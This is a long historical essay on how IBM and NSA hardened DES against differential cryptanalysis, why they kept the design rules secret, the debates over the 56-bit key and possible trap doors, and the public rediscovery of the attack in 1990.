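Stanford researchers were studying DES well before the government adopted it. *Preliminary Remarks on the National Bureau of Standards Proposed Standard Encryption Algorithm* (Diffie, 1975) dates from May 1975. In September 1976 Diffie, Hellman, Ralph Merkle and four others completed a longer study, which they called an initial attempt to cryptanalyse the standard, and revised it that November. Coppersmith credits them with discovering several of the design criteria by reverse engineering.

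NSA's comments on the Lexar study, dated June 1977, show how much outsiders could work out about the design criteria. NSA confirmed that S-4 and S-5 were among them, and that the designers had required that no S-box be affine, meaning linear apart from a fixed flip of some output bits. It also said that a pattern of four zeros in one of Lexar's tables resulted from a design criterion. The zeros almost certainly correspond to the four differences that S-6 covers. NBS printed all this in September 1977.

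Lexar's table listed what happened to the outputs for each possible change in the six input bits, which brought Lexar very close to differential cryptanalysis. But Lexar used the table to judge how well the S-boxes mixed their inputs. The findings that NSA took from it concern how many output bits change, whereas the attack depends on which bits change and how often.

Outsiders also knew a case in which differences cancel exactly. If someone flips every bit of the message and every bit of the key, every bit of the ciphertext flips too, because the two flips cancel before they reach the S-boxes and leave their inputs unchanged. An attacker who has the ciphertexts of a message and of its complement can use this to rule out two keys with one trial encryption, which roughly halves the work of a brute-force search. The critics considered this a minor flaw that might lead to larger reductions.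 In differential cryptanalysis only the messages differ, so the attacker can no longer predict the result with certainty but can follow many more differences.

At the 1976 workshop, IBM's Alan Konheim asked whether anyone could recover a key given virtually unlimited messages and ciphertexts. David Snow of the Mitre Corporation suggested using a guessed key to encrypt forward and decrypt backward to the middle of the cipher, hoping that a nearly correct key would give nearly matching results. Hellman called this "key clustering" and didn't see how it would save more than one bit of key. Tuchman replied that IBM had tried something very similar without success. Like differential cryptanalysis, Snow's proposal depended on changes not having spread fully after a few rounds. However, it relied on closeness between keys and provided no way to check six bits of the key separately.

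Researchers were still working along these lines in 1984, when *Dependence of output on input in DES* traced how changes pass through the expansion, the S-boxes and the key schedule. It used the results to discuss key clustering and cases where different inputs to F give the same output. The three-S-box pattern depends on such cases, so this work came even closer to differential cryptanalysis.

The Stanford group probably stopped short partly because they suspected a trap door. They were searching the S-boxes for a hidden weakness, and a rule that strengthened the cipher was a poor clue to one. Hellman also had a more immediate complaint about the 56-bit key, which he thought an attacker could already find by brute force.

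Hardening DES against differential cryptanalysis made the attack harder to discover. A difference between two inputs scatters as it passes through full DES, as the designers intended, and shows no sign that the approach works better on other ciphers. Lexar broke a toy version with two rounds, but this revealed little because almost any method works on two rounds. Versions with six or eight rounds would have been more informative, because differential cryptanalysis works on them while simpler methods begin to fail.

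There were also few people to do the work. NBS counted fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside NSA, about 35 of them in universities. Robert Blanc of NBS observed at the workshop that nobody had presented a property that could be added to make the S-boxes more secure. Several participants wanted random S-boxes instead, which would have removed the protection because a random S-box would almost never satisfy S-4.

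### Whether a censored list would have been safe

NSA's comments accidentally tested whether publishing the design rules would give away the attack. After September 1977, anyone who read the workshop report and looked at the tables could have learned S-1, S-3, S-4 and S-5, a weak form of S-2, and very probably S-6. No one published differential cryptanalysis until 1990. This suggests that IBM could have released the first six rules without revealing the attack to the public, though foreign agencies may have worked it out in private. S-6 was the riskiest of the six to release because, oddly, it required only that two outputs be different.

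The censored list would have had to leave out both S-7 and S-8, making it much less useful to people who wanted to check the cipher. They could have counted active S-boxes, but without S-7 they would have had no probability to attach to each one, and without S-8 they would have had no reason to examine the pattern that determines how much work the best attack takes. Another company that followed only the first six rules could also have built a cipher with a path through three S-boxes much better for an attacker than the one in DES, without any way of knowing it.

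## Why IBM and NSA withheld the reasons for the design

IBM didn't publish its design rules, even in censored form. Its engineers said publicly in 1976 that NSA had asked them to keep the rules secret, and later accounts from both organizations confirm this. The accounts differ on whether IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis itself or learned of it from NSA, and on how much NSA shaped a cipher it was supposed to evaluate.

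### From a patent to an agreement

IBM had run into government secrecy before it submitted anything to NBS. In June 1971 it applied for a patent on Feistel's cipher. In *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*, Konheim, who was Feistel's manager, recalls that the government put a secrecy order on the application on 17 October 1973 and lifted it four weeks later. He thought the order ludicrous because Feistel had already given the secret away. Victor Siber, then an IBM patent lawyer, suggested to him that the government might have wanted the order as a bargaining chip. Neither man describes an actual bargain, but IBM now knew that the government could hold up its cipher business.

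IBM was also learning to attack ciphers. On 7 May 1973 its Science Advisory Committee decided that the company would use a single cryptographic design and would need its own codebreakers to test it. IBM also hired two outside consultants. One claimed he could break Lucifer with 20 messages and their ciphertexts, but failed. The other, James Simons, a mathematician who had worked for an NSA contractor, reported finding no way to recover the key from any number of such pairs.

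*American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), NSA's internal history, says that the entries NBS received in 1973 were so disappointing that NSA began designing a cipher itself. Then Howard Rosenblum, NSA's deputy director for research and engineering, discovered that Tuchman was adapting Lucifer for general use. NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work with the agency on the design. IBM submitted its cipher in August 1974, and NBS, in consultation with NSA, judged it the best of the entries.

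NSA had therefore helped improve an entry that it also helped judge. This left nobody of comparable skill to vouch for the result independently.

IBM also wanted to sell its products abroad, which required government approval. Tuchman told the NBS workshop in September 1976 that IBM had applied for export approval and discovered that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles". NSA then asked IBM not to divulge them. Coppersmith explains that disclosing the rules would have revealed the attack, but he doesn't say who decided to withhold them. Tuchman and the Senate committee both say that NSA made the request. Tuchman later wrote to Konheim that NSA had cared most about keeping the design criteria secret, and the T attack in particular.

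Some people at NSA wanted to keep much more than differential cryptanalysis out of public discussion. Johnson describes a debate there in late 1977 and early 1978 about how to respond to academic cryptography. One faction argued for doing nothing, because any public discussion would make people more aware of weak ciphers and might lead other countries to buy better ones. By that reasoning, explaining the S-boxes would have done some harm even if the explanation revealed nothing sensitive.

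Agreeing was easy for IBM because it wanted its cipher to become the federal standard and wanted to export it, and both depended on the government. IBM also gave up little income by keeping quiet, because it licensed the relevant patents free of charge to anyone making, using or selling DES in the United States.

### Who found the attack

The main accounts come from people with different loyalties, writing or speaking over several decades:

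| Account | NSA's part in designing the S-boxes | How IBM came to hold a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Tuchman at the 1976 workshop | None; IBM alone was responsible | IBM's own principles coincided with classified ones |
| NSA's comments on the Lexar study, 1977 | NSA only evaluated the finished algorithm | Not discussed |
| Senate committee, 1978 | NSA assisted indirectly | IBM learned something sensitive when NSA tested the algorithm |
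| Coppersmith, 1994 | NSA gave technical advice | IBM knew the attack by 1974; he doesn't explain how |
| Johnson, 1998 | NSA worked closely with IBM to strengthen them | Not discussed |
| Tuchman's email to Konheim | Not discussed | IBM Research found the attack |

Steven Levy's *Crypto* (2001) also credits IBM's researchers with finding the attack. Levy drew on Konheim, who belonged to the same IBM team as Tuchman and Coppersmith, so these accounts are not fully independent. But these men were in a position to know, and their story is plausible because IBM had mathematicians looking for attacks from 1973 onwards. Konheim also recalls that outside experts with classified experience wouldn't share what they knew, so his department had to work out for itself whether DES was strong.

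In the Senate committee's version, by contrast, NSA's tests taught IBM something sensitive, which would mean that at least part of the secret came from NSA. The committee presented this as IBM's reply at the workshop, but the minutes that Branstad and colleagues published record Tuchman describing principles that IBM already had. The committee also dated the workshop to September 1977, when NBS published the minutes, a year after it took place. The minutes are the better record of what IBM said there, but the committee's staff interviewed people from IBM separately, and one of them may have given them this version.

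The dates are also consistent with either IBM finding the attack itself early in 1974 or NSA giving it a hint. Coppersmith says that IBM knew the attack "as early as 1974", and in Johnson's narrative Tuchman was working with NSA before IBM's submission that August. Tuchman's clearance makes it harder to tell which happened, because someone who receives a secret officially can't freely explain which parts he had already worked out.

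The accounts of the S-boxes may conflict less than they seem to. They would be consistent if IBM generated candidate tables and NSA ran its own tests, then told IBM which ones to discard without explaining why. Johnson could fairly call that strengthening the S-boxes, and the committee could call it indirect assistance. Tuchman could still say that NSA "did not dictate a single wire!", as the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes him. None of them describes such an exchange, so this is only one way to reconcile their accounts.

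NSA's public comments of June 1977 are harder to reconcile with its own history. NSA wrote that IBM had designed the algorithm and that NSA had evaluated it at NBS's request, but didn't mention the joint work that Johnson describes. Even in the copy of Johnson's history released in 2007, censors blacked out the passage on NSA's part in strengthening the S-boxes.

NSA probably knew the attack before IBM did, if Tuchman was right that IBM's principles matched some that were already classified. But he didn't say which ones matched. A match on S-7 or S-8 would be close to proof that NSA knew the attack, but a match on S-4 would be weak evidence because S-4 looks like ordinary good design.

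It remains unsettled whether IBM knew of the attack before NSA cleared Tuchman, what changed in the S-boxes after NSA tested them, and when NSA learned of the attack.

### The key-length bargain

The argument about DES's 56-bit key was over who had chosen that length and why. It didn't depend on secret mathematics, because anyone could see how long the key was and calculate how long a search would take.

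Hellman told the 1976 workshop he had information that NSA had set the key size. NSA's push for 48 bits largely supports his claim, though the Senate committee said only that NSA had "convinced" IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. Tuchman told Konheim that the limits of the chip had determined the size.

Space on the chip was tight, and a company short of space would have had less reason to resist NSA's request. But a DES device has to accept a 64-bit key, because the standard adds eight bits to the 56-bit key to detect errors when someone enters it. Howard Campaigne, who led the workshop's mathematics group, saw no real limit on key size. NBS's S. Jeffery answered that Motorola expected a 10% more complex chip to take about two more years, and that Collins Radio said it couldn't build its high-speed chip at all with a longer key. These were objections to changing a finished design in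 1976, so they don't explain how the key came to be 56 bits. Chip space also doesn't explain well why NSA wanted only 48.

The difference between these lengths is large. The second column below assumes a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. The third is based on a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built in 1998 for about $130,000. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, that machine found a DES key in 4.5 days on average. The column's other figures assume the same speed for the other key lengths.

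| Key length | Million-chip machine, all keys | 1998 machine, average search |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 56 bits | 20 hours | 4.5 days |
| 64 bits | 7 months | 3.2 years |

At the workshop, Hellman put the cost of a million-chip machine at $20 million. Tuchman thought it would cost ten times as much and would not be available before 1981. Diffie and Hellman expected the price to fall to $200,000 within ten years. A public machine in that price range took about twice that long to appear, and it was slower than the one they had in mind. Most scientists whom the Senate committee consulted thought DES was adequate for five to ten years, and judging by the public evidence, they were right.

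NSA may have been trying to protect Americans. Its help with the S-boxes fits that explanation, and so does its recommendation that the Federal Reserve Board use DES for transferring funds, which would have been reckless if NSA had expected the Soviet Union to break DES soon. NSA also proposed a more sophisticated algorithm in 1987, but the banks had invested heavily in DES and asked to keep it.

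NSA's request for a 48-bit key is hard to explain if its only aim was protection. Such a key is 65,000 times easier to find than a 64-bit one. The workshop's mathematics group called 48 bits unacceptable for a standard and said that 64 would have been better than 56.

A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *An Open Source Analysis of NSA Cryptologic Capabilities* offers a more innocent explanation. He says NSA called a cipher secure only if no other attack was easier than guessing the key, so it shortened the DES key to match the cipher's real strength. This explanation has some merit, because a longer key would have added very little protection against differential cryptanalysis. A 64-bit key would have made DES look stronger than it was against an attacker who could choose the messages.

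But if NSA was matching the key to the cipher's strength, it is unclear why it asked for 48 bits and accepted 56. The 48-bit request is close to the 2^47 chosen messages in Biham and Shamir's attack, but that figure depends on their later refinements, and none of these accounts shows that NSA had those in 1974.

The less charitable explanation is that NSA wanted to read other people's DES traffic. This explains why it wanted a 48-bit key, but not why it helped strengthen the S-boxes. One possible reason is that NSA lost little by helping. An agency that mostly intercepts messages can seldom choose what its targets encrypt, so a weakness to a chosen-plaintext attack would often have been no use to it. Any country with good enough cryptanalysts could also use a mathematical shortcut, whereas NSA could expect to be among the first to afford a brute-force machine.

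Johnson gives direct evidence of this kind of motive. He writes that once NSA had decided to help NBS, the debate turned to "minimizing the damage". One hope was that a single influential standard would drive out competing ciphers and leave NSA with fewer to worry about. That hope would be odd unless NSA expected to have some chance of breaking that standard.

It doesn't follow that NSA could read DES at the time. A reader's comment on Schneier's blog (2008) quotes NSA's once-secret lectures on communications security, whose author still saw "no solution to DES short of a brute force exhaustion". ScienceBlogs' *How the NSA weakened an encryption device* describes a Dutch pocket teletype that used DES until NSA had it replaced with a method that researchers later found easy to crack. If NSA had had an easy way into DES, it would have had little reason to have it replaced. Both are evidence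 against a trap door, though neither rules one out.

A careful user could also compensate for the short key by encrypting several times with different keys. The workshop recommended this for sensitive uses, and the IBM team had it in mind from the start. The short key was therefore more dangerous to users who bought a DES chip and trusted it than to a foreign government that took expert advice.

The bargain makes most sense if NSA was divided. Its codemakers got a cipher with no known practical shortcut, and its codebreakers got a key short enough that they might one day find it by brute force. The strong S-boxes fit either group's motive, so they are weak evidence that NSA had good intentions. The request for a 48-bit key is better evidence of NSA's motives, and it suggests that the agency wanted to be able to break the cipher.

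### The September 1976 workshop

On 21 and 22 September 1976, NBS brought 42 people together in Gaithersburg, Maryland, to look for mathematical weaknesses in DES. IBM sent Tuchman and Konheim, and Stanford sent Diffie and Hellman. No participant listed NSA as an employer, so Tuchman had to defend NSA's secrecy request without the agency there.

Neil Sloane of Bell Labs remarked that the S-boxes looked constructed rather than random. Tuchman agreed, and said that IBM had chosen them to make the cipher stronger. John Scantlin of Lexar asked if he could tell the group how. Tuchman replied that NSA had asked IBM not to explain. Hellman later asked whether all of IBM's attacks on the cipher were classified too. "Yes, they are," Tuchman said, and added that NSA didn't want IBM to release details of any attack it had tried.

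This answer disturbed even people who liked the cipher. Robert Morris of Bell Labs thought well-designed S-boxes must be better than random ones, but was shocked that IBM wouldn't discuss them. Diffie asked how a federal standard could be based on classified principles. Herbert Bright, a consultant who wanted DES in use soon, was surprised and disappointed that IBM couldn't publish mathematics it had discovered independently.

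The silence strengthened the belief in a trap door because outsiders would see the same evidence whether the designers had hidden a strength or a weakness in a table. In both cases, the table wouldn't be random and the designers would refuse to explain it. Finding more structure therefore couldn't reassure anyone. Scantlin said Lexar became more uneasy as its analysis went further. The minutes also mention a participant who had found no weakness in the S-boxes but thought their structure might resemble one that hid a trap door.

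Tuchman said that IBM had spent 17 man-years on analysis without finding a shortcut, that it had put in no trap door, and that NSA's interest in the design principles was "only an accident". He invited the critics to attack the cipher until they were as frustrated as IBM had been. His claim about shortcuts was defensible, since the T attack was impractical against DES. But his listeners could not know that IBM was withholding an attack that worked on weaker ciphers.

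Julian Bigelow, who chaired the workshop, reported a consensus that IBM and NSA should release as much as possible about the attacks that had failed. He wanted a description of each test, the effort that went into it and why the attack failed. This might have been harmless for most attacks, but an honest description of the T attack would have had to explain both the attack and the rules that stopped it. NSA wanted to keep that information secret, even though it was the evidence most likely to calm the critics.

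Some of the suspicion was commercial. Scantlin and Morris thought IBM's private knowledge of the design gave it an advantage in making chips. Bigelow disagreed, because every manufacturer had the full algorithm. NBS had also required that entries offer "a known level of protection", but after the agreement with NSA, the only people who knew the reasons for believing in that level couldn't discuss them.

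Most participants nevertheless accepted Tuchman's explanation, and the workshop concluded that the government should adopt DES. Bigelow thought the idea of a trap door foolish. Jeffery told the critics that it was wrong to assume impropriety without evidence, and asked them to say what was wrong with the S-boxes, which was a fair challenge but hard to meet without knowing what the tables were for. Hellman conceded that DES was probably the best standard available for the time being, but insisted that NSA declassify the material behind it.

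NBS gave its formal answer in the published report a year later. The government always classified the design criteria for its own cryptographic systems, so where IBM's criteria overlapped with these, neither the government nor IBM would publish them. NBS thought a standard could still be proper if it was useful, gave competitors an equal chance to use it, and was explicit enough for them to build. This dealt with the manufacturers' complaint but gave users no new reason to trust the cipher. The policy was also inconsistent, since the same report printed NSA's confirmation of several of the rules.

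Johnson blames much of the uproar on bad timing. Congressional investigations had just exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, and the public remembered the accusations against NSA better than the findings that cleared it. Kahn, the best-known independent authority on cryptography, supported the trap-door theory in 1976, and writers around the world repeated it. At another time, people might have been more willing to accept that the design was stronger for reasons that couldn't be disclosed.

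### What the Senate review could settle

In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that papers for a coming conference might violate export regulations. Journalists found out where he worked and reported the letter as an attempt by NSA to suppress research. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence opened its inquiry late that year, and its staff investigated this accusation together with the charges about DES. They interviewed people from NSA, NBS, IBM and other organisations, studied more than 200 pages of documents, and wrote a classified report. In April 1978 the committee published a summary a few pages long.

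The committee's finding that NSA had not tampered with the design is evidence against the crudest version of the trap-door theory, in which NSA forced IBM to put a weakness into the S-boxes. The committee's staff could question both IBM and NSA about matters that neither would discuss in public. If NSA had forced IBM to add a weakness, several people at IBM would probably have known, and any of them could have told the staff in private.

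But that finding was about NSA's conduct, and outsiders also wanted to know whether the cipher had a flaw. NSA could have noticed one in IBM's design and kept quiet, without tampering with anything. IBM's engineers would then have sincerely denied that there was a flaw. The committee could offer only NSA's certification that, to the best of its knowledge, DES had no statistical or mathematical weakness, and a reader who distrusted NSA had no reason to accept that.

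The committee also could not check the mathematics itself. It admitted that it could not settle how long a brute-force search would take, and relied on the scientists it had consulted. Its description of the S-boxes as the part of the algorithm that "governs the iterative process" was poor, because the S-boxes are eight lookup tables.

Johnson's history, which NSA kept secret for years, allows a partial check on the committee's other findings. The committee concluded that Meyer had written his letter on his own initiative, and Johnson agrees. But he adds that Meyer had been promoting the same idea inside NSA, where officials were considering it along with several others. The committee also found that NSA hadn't pressed the National Science Foundation (NSF) to stop funding cryptographic research, although some officials had raised concerns about certain grants. Johnson writes that two NSA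 officials visited NSF in April 1977, and that NSF refused during the visit to let NSA control its grants. He also writes that NSA "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public".

These details don't make the committee's findings false, but they would have mattered to the critics. Similarly, the summary stated that NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter DES key but omitted that NSA had wanted an even shorter one. Its account of the S-boxes may also be accurate but incomplete.

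Johnson writes that the inquiry gave NSA a "clean bill of health" but did little to quiet the academics. They couldn't read the interviews or the documents, so they had to trust the committee's judgement of people they already distrusted. In January 2017, a contributor to the mailing-list thread *FOI of NSA's cryptanalysis of DES* was still urging someone to file a freedom-of-information request for the staff report.

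## The public rediscovery, and what the secrecy gained and cost

Outsiders had studied the S-boxes of DES for more than a decade, but they rediscovered differential cryptanalysis through work on a different cipher. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, which had the same overall structure as DES but used simple additions and rotations in each round so that cheap eight-bit processors could run it quickly. Its designers evidently didn't know about the attack that IBM had guarded against. FEAL was so weak against this attack that several researchers discovered it while trying to break the cipher.

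### From FEAL to full DES

The first version of FEAL had four rounds. In 1988 Bert den Boer published an attack on it that compared the encryptions of two related messages and needed between 100 and 10,000 chosen messages. Coppersmith saw some of the ideas of differential cryptanalysis in this work. NTT doubled the rounds to eight, and its designers described both versions as better than DES in several respects. In 1990 Sean Murphy broke the four-round version with only 20 chosen messages. Coppersmith counts Murphy's paper as the first to publish differential cryptanalysis.

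Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had begun their work in Israel in 1988, and they too credit FEAL with prompting the first version of their attack. At a conference in 1989, Shamir demonstrated an attack on DES reduced to eight rounds but didn't explain how it worked. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990), dated 19 July, described the technique in full. Shamir presented it the next month at Crypto '90, and Gilmore (1990), in *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"*, called it the biggest news of the conference.

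Biham and Shamir's attack was a large advance over earlier public work. In 1985 David Chaum and Jan-Hendrik Evertse cut the search for a six-round DES key by a factor of four, and proved that their kind of attack couldn't extend to eight rounds. In 1987 Donald Davies found an attack that might have worked on eight rounds with about 2^40 known messages, but on full DES it needed more messages than a 64-bit block allows. Biham and Shamir could find a six-round key in less than 0.3 seconds on a personal computer, using 240 ciphertexts.

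The 1990 version of Biham and Shamir's attack beat brute force on DES with up to 15 rounds, one fewer than the real cipher has. They circulated a refined attack on all 16 rounds in December 1991 and presented it in August 1992. One version of Lucifer, IBM's earlier cipher, already had 16 rounds, and Coppersmith doesn't mention the number of rounds among his design rules, so IBM may not have chosen 16 to defeat the 1990 attack.

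FEAL did much worse than DES. According to Biham and Shamir's book, breaking eight-round FEAL takes 128 chosen messages, while breaking eight-round DES takes about 16,000. At 16 rounds, FEAL takes 2^29 and DES takes 2^47, about 260,000 times as many. After eight-round FEAL was broken, NTT responded with a version that could have any even number of rounds, and another with a 128-bit key. Biham and Shamir could still break both versions with up to 31 rounds faster than by trying every 64-bit key. FEAL, which NTT had introduced with four rounds for speed, therefore needed at least 32.

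### What small changes do to DES

Biham and Shamir also attacked altered versions of DES. The table shows how many pairs of chosen messages the earlier, unrefined attack needs against all 16 rounds.

| S-boxes | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| The originals | 2^57 |
| Each S-box built from four random permutations | 2^43 to 2^47 |
| The originals with one entry changed | 2^37 |
| Completely random | 2^20 |

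Random S-boxes are weak because two inputs that differ only in the middle two bits often give the same output. Such a difference enters only one S-box, so the attacker needs the outputs to match at one S-box in every second round, while in real DES they must match at three. In 97% of random sets, at least one such difference gives matching outputs with a chance of 1 in 8 or better, compared with 1 in 234 for DES. A machine that encrypts a million blocks a second could produce the two million messages for this attack in about two seconds.

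S-boxes built from four random permutations satisfy rule S-3, which requires that a change confined to the middle four input bits always change the output. This makes differential cryptanalysis much harder, but attacking most sets of these S-boxes still takes between 1,000 and 16,000 times fewer pairs than attacking the originals. The rest of the originals' resistance comes from IBM's other rules and its choice among the tables that passed them.

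The most striking result comes from changing a single entry. In S-box 1, the input 000000 gives 14 and the input 000100 gives 13. Replacing that 13 with a 14 gives a difference in one middle bit a 1 in 32 chance of cancelling. Because this involves only one S-box, it is much more likely than the original pattern, which has a 1 in 234 chance. Over 15 rounds, the advantage means the attack takes a million times less work.

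Even reordering the original S-boxes can weaken the cipher. If S-boxes 1, 7 and 4 are adjacent, the best three-S-box pattern has a 1 in 73 chance of surviving. Biham and Shamir say in one chapter that attacking this version takes 2^46 chosen messages, and in another that it takes 2^38. The lower figure is about what their refined attack would need, because six rounds at 1 in 73 give a probability of about 2^-37. The figure for the original order is 2^47.

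They got similar results for other parts of the cipher. No replacement for the permutation P makes DES stronger against their main attack, and about 9% of random replacements allow another attack with between 2^20 and 2^42 pairs. Using addition instead of XOR to combine the key with the message makes DES weaker, even though addition looks more complicated.

A cipher is unlikely to get worse under nearly every change unless its designers had worked against this attack or something very like it. Readers of these results could therefore infer, before anyone at IBM confirmed it, that the company had known of the danger, but they couldn't infer the whole set of rules. Biham and Shamir's book lists five publicly known rules, including S-4, S-5 and S-6 but not S-7 or S-8.

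### When the secret ended

Coppersmith says that IBM knew the technique as early as 1974. Researchers published it in 1990, so it stayed secret for about 16 years, or longer if the NSA knew it before IBM did.

IBM's staff first confirmed their knowledge of the attack in about 1992, shortly before Biham and Shamir sent their 1993 book to the publisher. Coppersmith told them that his team had known of it in 1974 and had designed DES to defeat it. Biham and Shamir report that the team had kept this secret for 18 years and broke its silence because the pair had rediscovered and published the method. When they asked whether it was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew, Coppersmith refused to answer, but he repeated his belief that DES was still viable.

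The reasons for DES's design stayed secret for about 20 years. IBM's journal received Coppersmith's paper in March 1993 and published it in May 1994. By then the attack that the design rules would have revealed had been public for nearly four years, so the original reason for secrecy no longer applied. NSA may have had another reason. Boak (1981), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, told new NSA staff why the agency wouldn't say whether it could break DES. A "no" would reveal an upper limit on its analytic power and a "yes" would reveal a lower one, and opponents could use either to judge their own ciphers. Confirming what the agency and IBM knew in 1974 would also have revealed something about the agency's analytic power.

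The delay also did a little harm. After Biham and Shamir published the attack, several researchers proposed making DES immune by giving it S-boxes with perfectly even difference tables, so that no output difference was more likely than any other. This takes rule S-7 to its extreme, and it makes the cipher much weaker. A difference in the middle bits of one S-box then cancels 1 time in 16, and the attack on 16 rounds needs only about 2^30 pairs. Biham and Shamir found that even a 29-round version would be weaker than DES. Someone who had read Coppersmith's explanation of S-3 could have spotted the mistake immediately, because that rule exists partly to stop such a difference from cancelling.

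### Inman's case for secrecy

Differential cryptanalysis was about as good a candidate for secrecy as any technique in cryptography. It worked on many cipher designs, and publishing it would have let every competent designer in the world defend against it as easily as IBM had.

Boak wrote that if first-class American mathematicians probed deeply into codebreaking, they would probably educate the countries whose messages NSA was reading, and those countries would improve their ciphers. He thought it possible, but less likely, that the mathematicians would publish something that endangered American systems. He also warned his colleagues against thinking only of the Soviet Union, whose cryptography was so advanced that some kinds of information would be of little use to it. The same information could be extremely valuable to other countries. By the 1970s a few American companies were selling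 cipher machines to governments in Africa, South America and the Middle East, so a published attack would soon have reached the people who designed such machines.

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became NSA's director in 1977, took this case to the public. A course slide at MIT CSAIL quotes his 1979 warning that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters" would seriously damage the government's ability to gather signals intelligence and protect its secrets. He gave a speech that year, and *Cryptologia* published his article *The NSA Perspective on Telecommunications Protection in the Nongovernmental Sector* in July.

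His proposal was narrower than his warning. According to Kahn, Inman wanted to restrict only "a central core of critical cryptologic information" whose spread would probably have a discernible effect on national security. Differential cryptanalysis would have fitted that description well. George Davida, a computer scientist whose cipher patent NSA had briefly suppressed, objected that nobody could say in advance which areas were critical. A mathematician might prove a theorem about how hard certain problems are to solve without ever thinking about ciphers, and Davida considered it trivial to turn such a theorem into an encryption method.

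DES users were safe from the attack throughout because IBM had hardened the cipher against it, and they would have been just as safe if IBM had published everything in 1975. Their safety counts in favor of secrecy only if NSA would otherwise have stopped IBM from using what it knew. That is possible, because the agency regarded some of IBM's design principles as classified, but no available account says that NSA made IBM choose between keeping its knowledge secret and not using it.

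### The voluntary review scheme

Corrigan-Gibbs describes in *Keeping Secrets* how Inman tried to turn his argument into policy. An internal panel gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask companies and universities to cooperate voluntarily. He seems to have tried for a law first, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons no matter who produces it. NSA's own history calls the bill "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over academic work.

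Inman then organised a voluntary system in which researchers could send NSA their cryptography papers before publication. He recalled that it ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Boak had already noted in 1981 that the government had little leverage. The public did not see cryptography as a danger comparable to nuclear weapons. Federal agencies paid for most serious academic research in the field, but the officials who awarded the grants mostly came from universities and sympathised with them. Boak expected the outcome to depend on the goodwill of influential academics.

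The case of differential cryptanalysis shows two further weaknesses in the scheme. It could do nothing about researchers abroad, such as Biham and Shamir, who developed their attack in Israel after studying a Japanese cipher. By objecting to a paper on differences in S-box outputs, NSA would also have told its author that the subject was worth pursuing. The agency had faced this problem before. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, Hellman tried to avoid conflict with NSA in the 1970s, but its staff wouldn't tell him which areas of research to stay away from. IBM had faced the same difficulty with its design rules.

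### What the intelligence agencies may have gained

No public source names a cipher that NSA or GCHQ broke with differential cryptanalysis, or a message they read because of it. This lack of examples doesn't show how useful the technique was, because agencies keep such successes secret for decades.

The gains seem to have been limited, at least for an agency that only listened and so couldn't choose what its targets encrypted. Even for eight-round FEAL, such an agency would have needed about 2^36 messages with their ciphertexts, which is 550 gigabytes of matching text. Few targets in the 1980s are likely to have supplied that much. An agency could have done much better if it had access to a working machine with the key still inside, or if it had improved the method beyond what Biham and Shamir published, and the public record doesn't rule out either.

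Inman later came to think he had overestimated the harm from open research. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that people outside government took up the academics' ideas much more slowly than he had expected, so less foreign traffic was encrypted than NSA had projected. Hellman added that people who do use good ciphers often make mistakes, such as choosing bad keys, that let an agency read their messages anyway. If foreign users were slow to adopt better ciphers and careless with the ones they had, publishing one more attack would have harmed NSA less than it feared.

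Inman was talking about public cryptography in general, and differential cryptanalysis may have been an exception. The buyers who mattered most to NSA were governments, which did buy cipher machines. A government's own designers would also have been more likely than a bank to read a paper on S-boxes and act on it. Kahn reported in 1979 that cheap electronics were already putting excellent cipher machines within reach of more countries, and that codebreakers were getting less intelligence as a result. An attack on weaker machines may therefore have become more valuable each year.

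Some of the facts that would settle the matter are still secret. NSA hasn't said when it discovered the attack or which ciphers it used it on, and Coppersmith wouldn't say whether his team knew a stronger one. Even the name seems to have been sensitive. Farquhar (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, recalls asking an officer of Australia's signals intelligence agency in the late 1990s what the allied agencies called the technique. After some thought, the officer declined to answer. This is one man's memory, but it fits the agencies' habit of keeping their history secret after the mathematics has become public.

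### What the secrecy cost

Between 1977 and 1990, designers who didn't know the attack produced a series of weak ciphers and hash functions. FEAL was one of them, and Biham and Shamir broke or damaged several others:

| Design | Where it came from | What Biham and Shamir needed |
|---|---|---|
| GDES | A modification of DES meant to run faster with no loss of security | 6 chosen messages, under 0.2 seconds |
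| Khafre, 16 rounds | Ralph Merkle | About 1,500 encryptions, about an hour |
| REDOC-II, one round of ten | Cryptech | About 2,300 encryptions, under a minute |
| Snefru, two-pass version | Merkle; offered as the Xerox secure hash function | Three minutes to find two messages with the same hash value |

These designers weren't amateurs. Merkle had belonged to the Stanford group that searched the DES S-boxes for a trap door in 1976, and about 14 years later the attack that those S-boxes were meant to stop broke his own designs. Cryptech had claimed that a single round of REDOC-II was strong enough and offered $5,000 for the best theoretical attack on it. The designer of GDES kept the hardened round function of DES but spread it over a larger block, without knowing that the function's strength depended on how the rounds fitted together.

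These failures also made secrecy valuable to NSA. When a designer who didn't know about the attack built a weak cipher, NSA gained a possible source of intelligence and the cipher's users lost protection. NSA couldn't limit this to foreigners. Merkle, for example, designed Snefru for an American company. If Soviet cryptanalysts also knew the attack, which Boak's respect for them makes plausible, the users of these American designs stood to lose. How much they lost is unknown. Biham and Shamir don't report that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, and several of the designs were so new that few people could have relied on them.

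Because critics of DES didn't know about the attack, they also proposed repairs that wouldn't have worked. Besides random S-boxes, they suggested giving each of the 16 rounds an independent key, for a total of 768 key bits. Biham and Shamir could break that version in at most 2^61 steps, only 32 times the work of trying every 56-bit key. If NBS had adopted either change, users would have thought DES was far more secure than it was.

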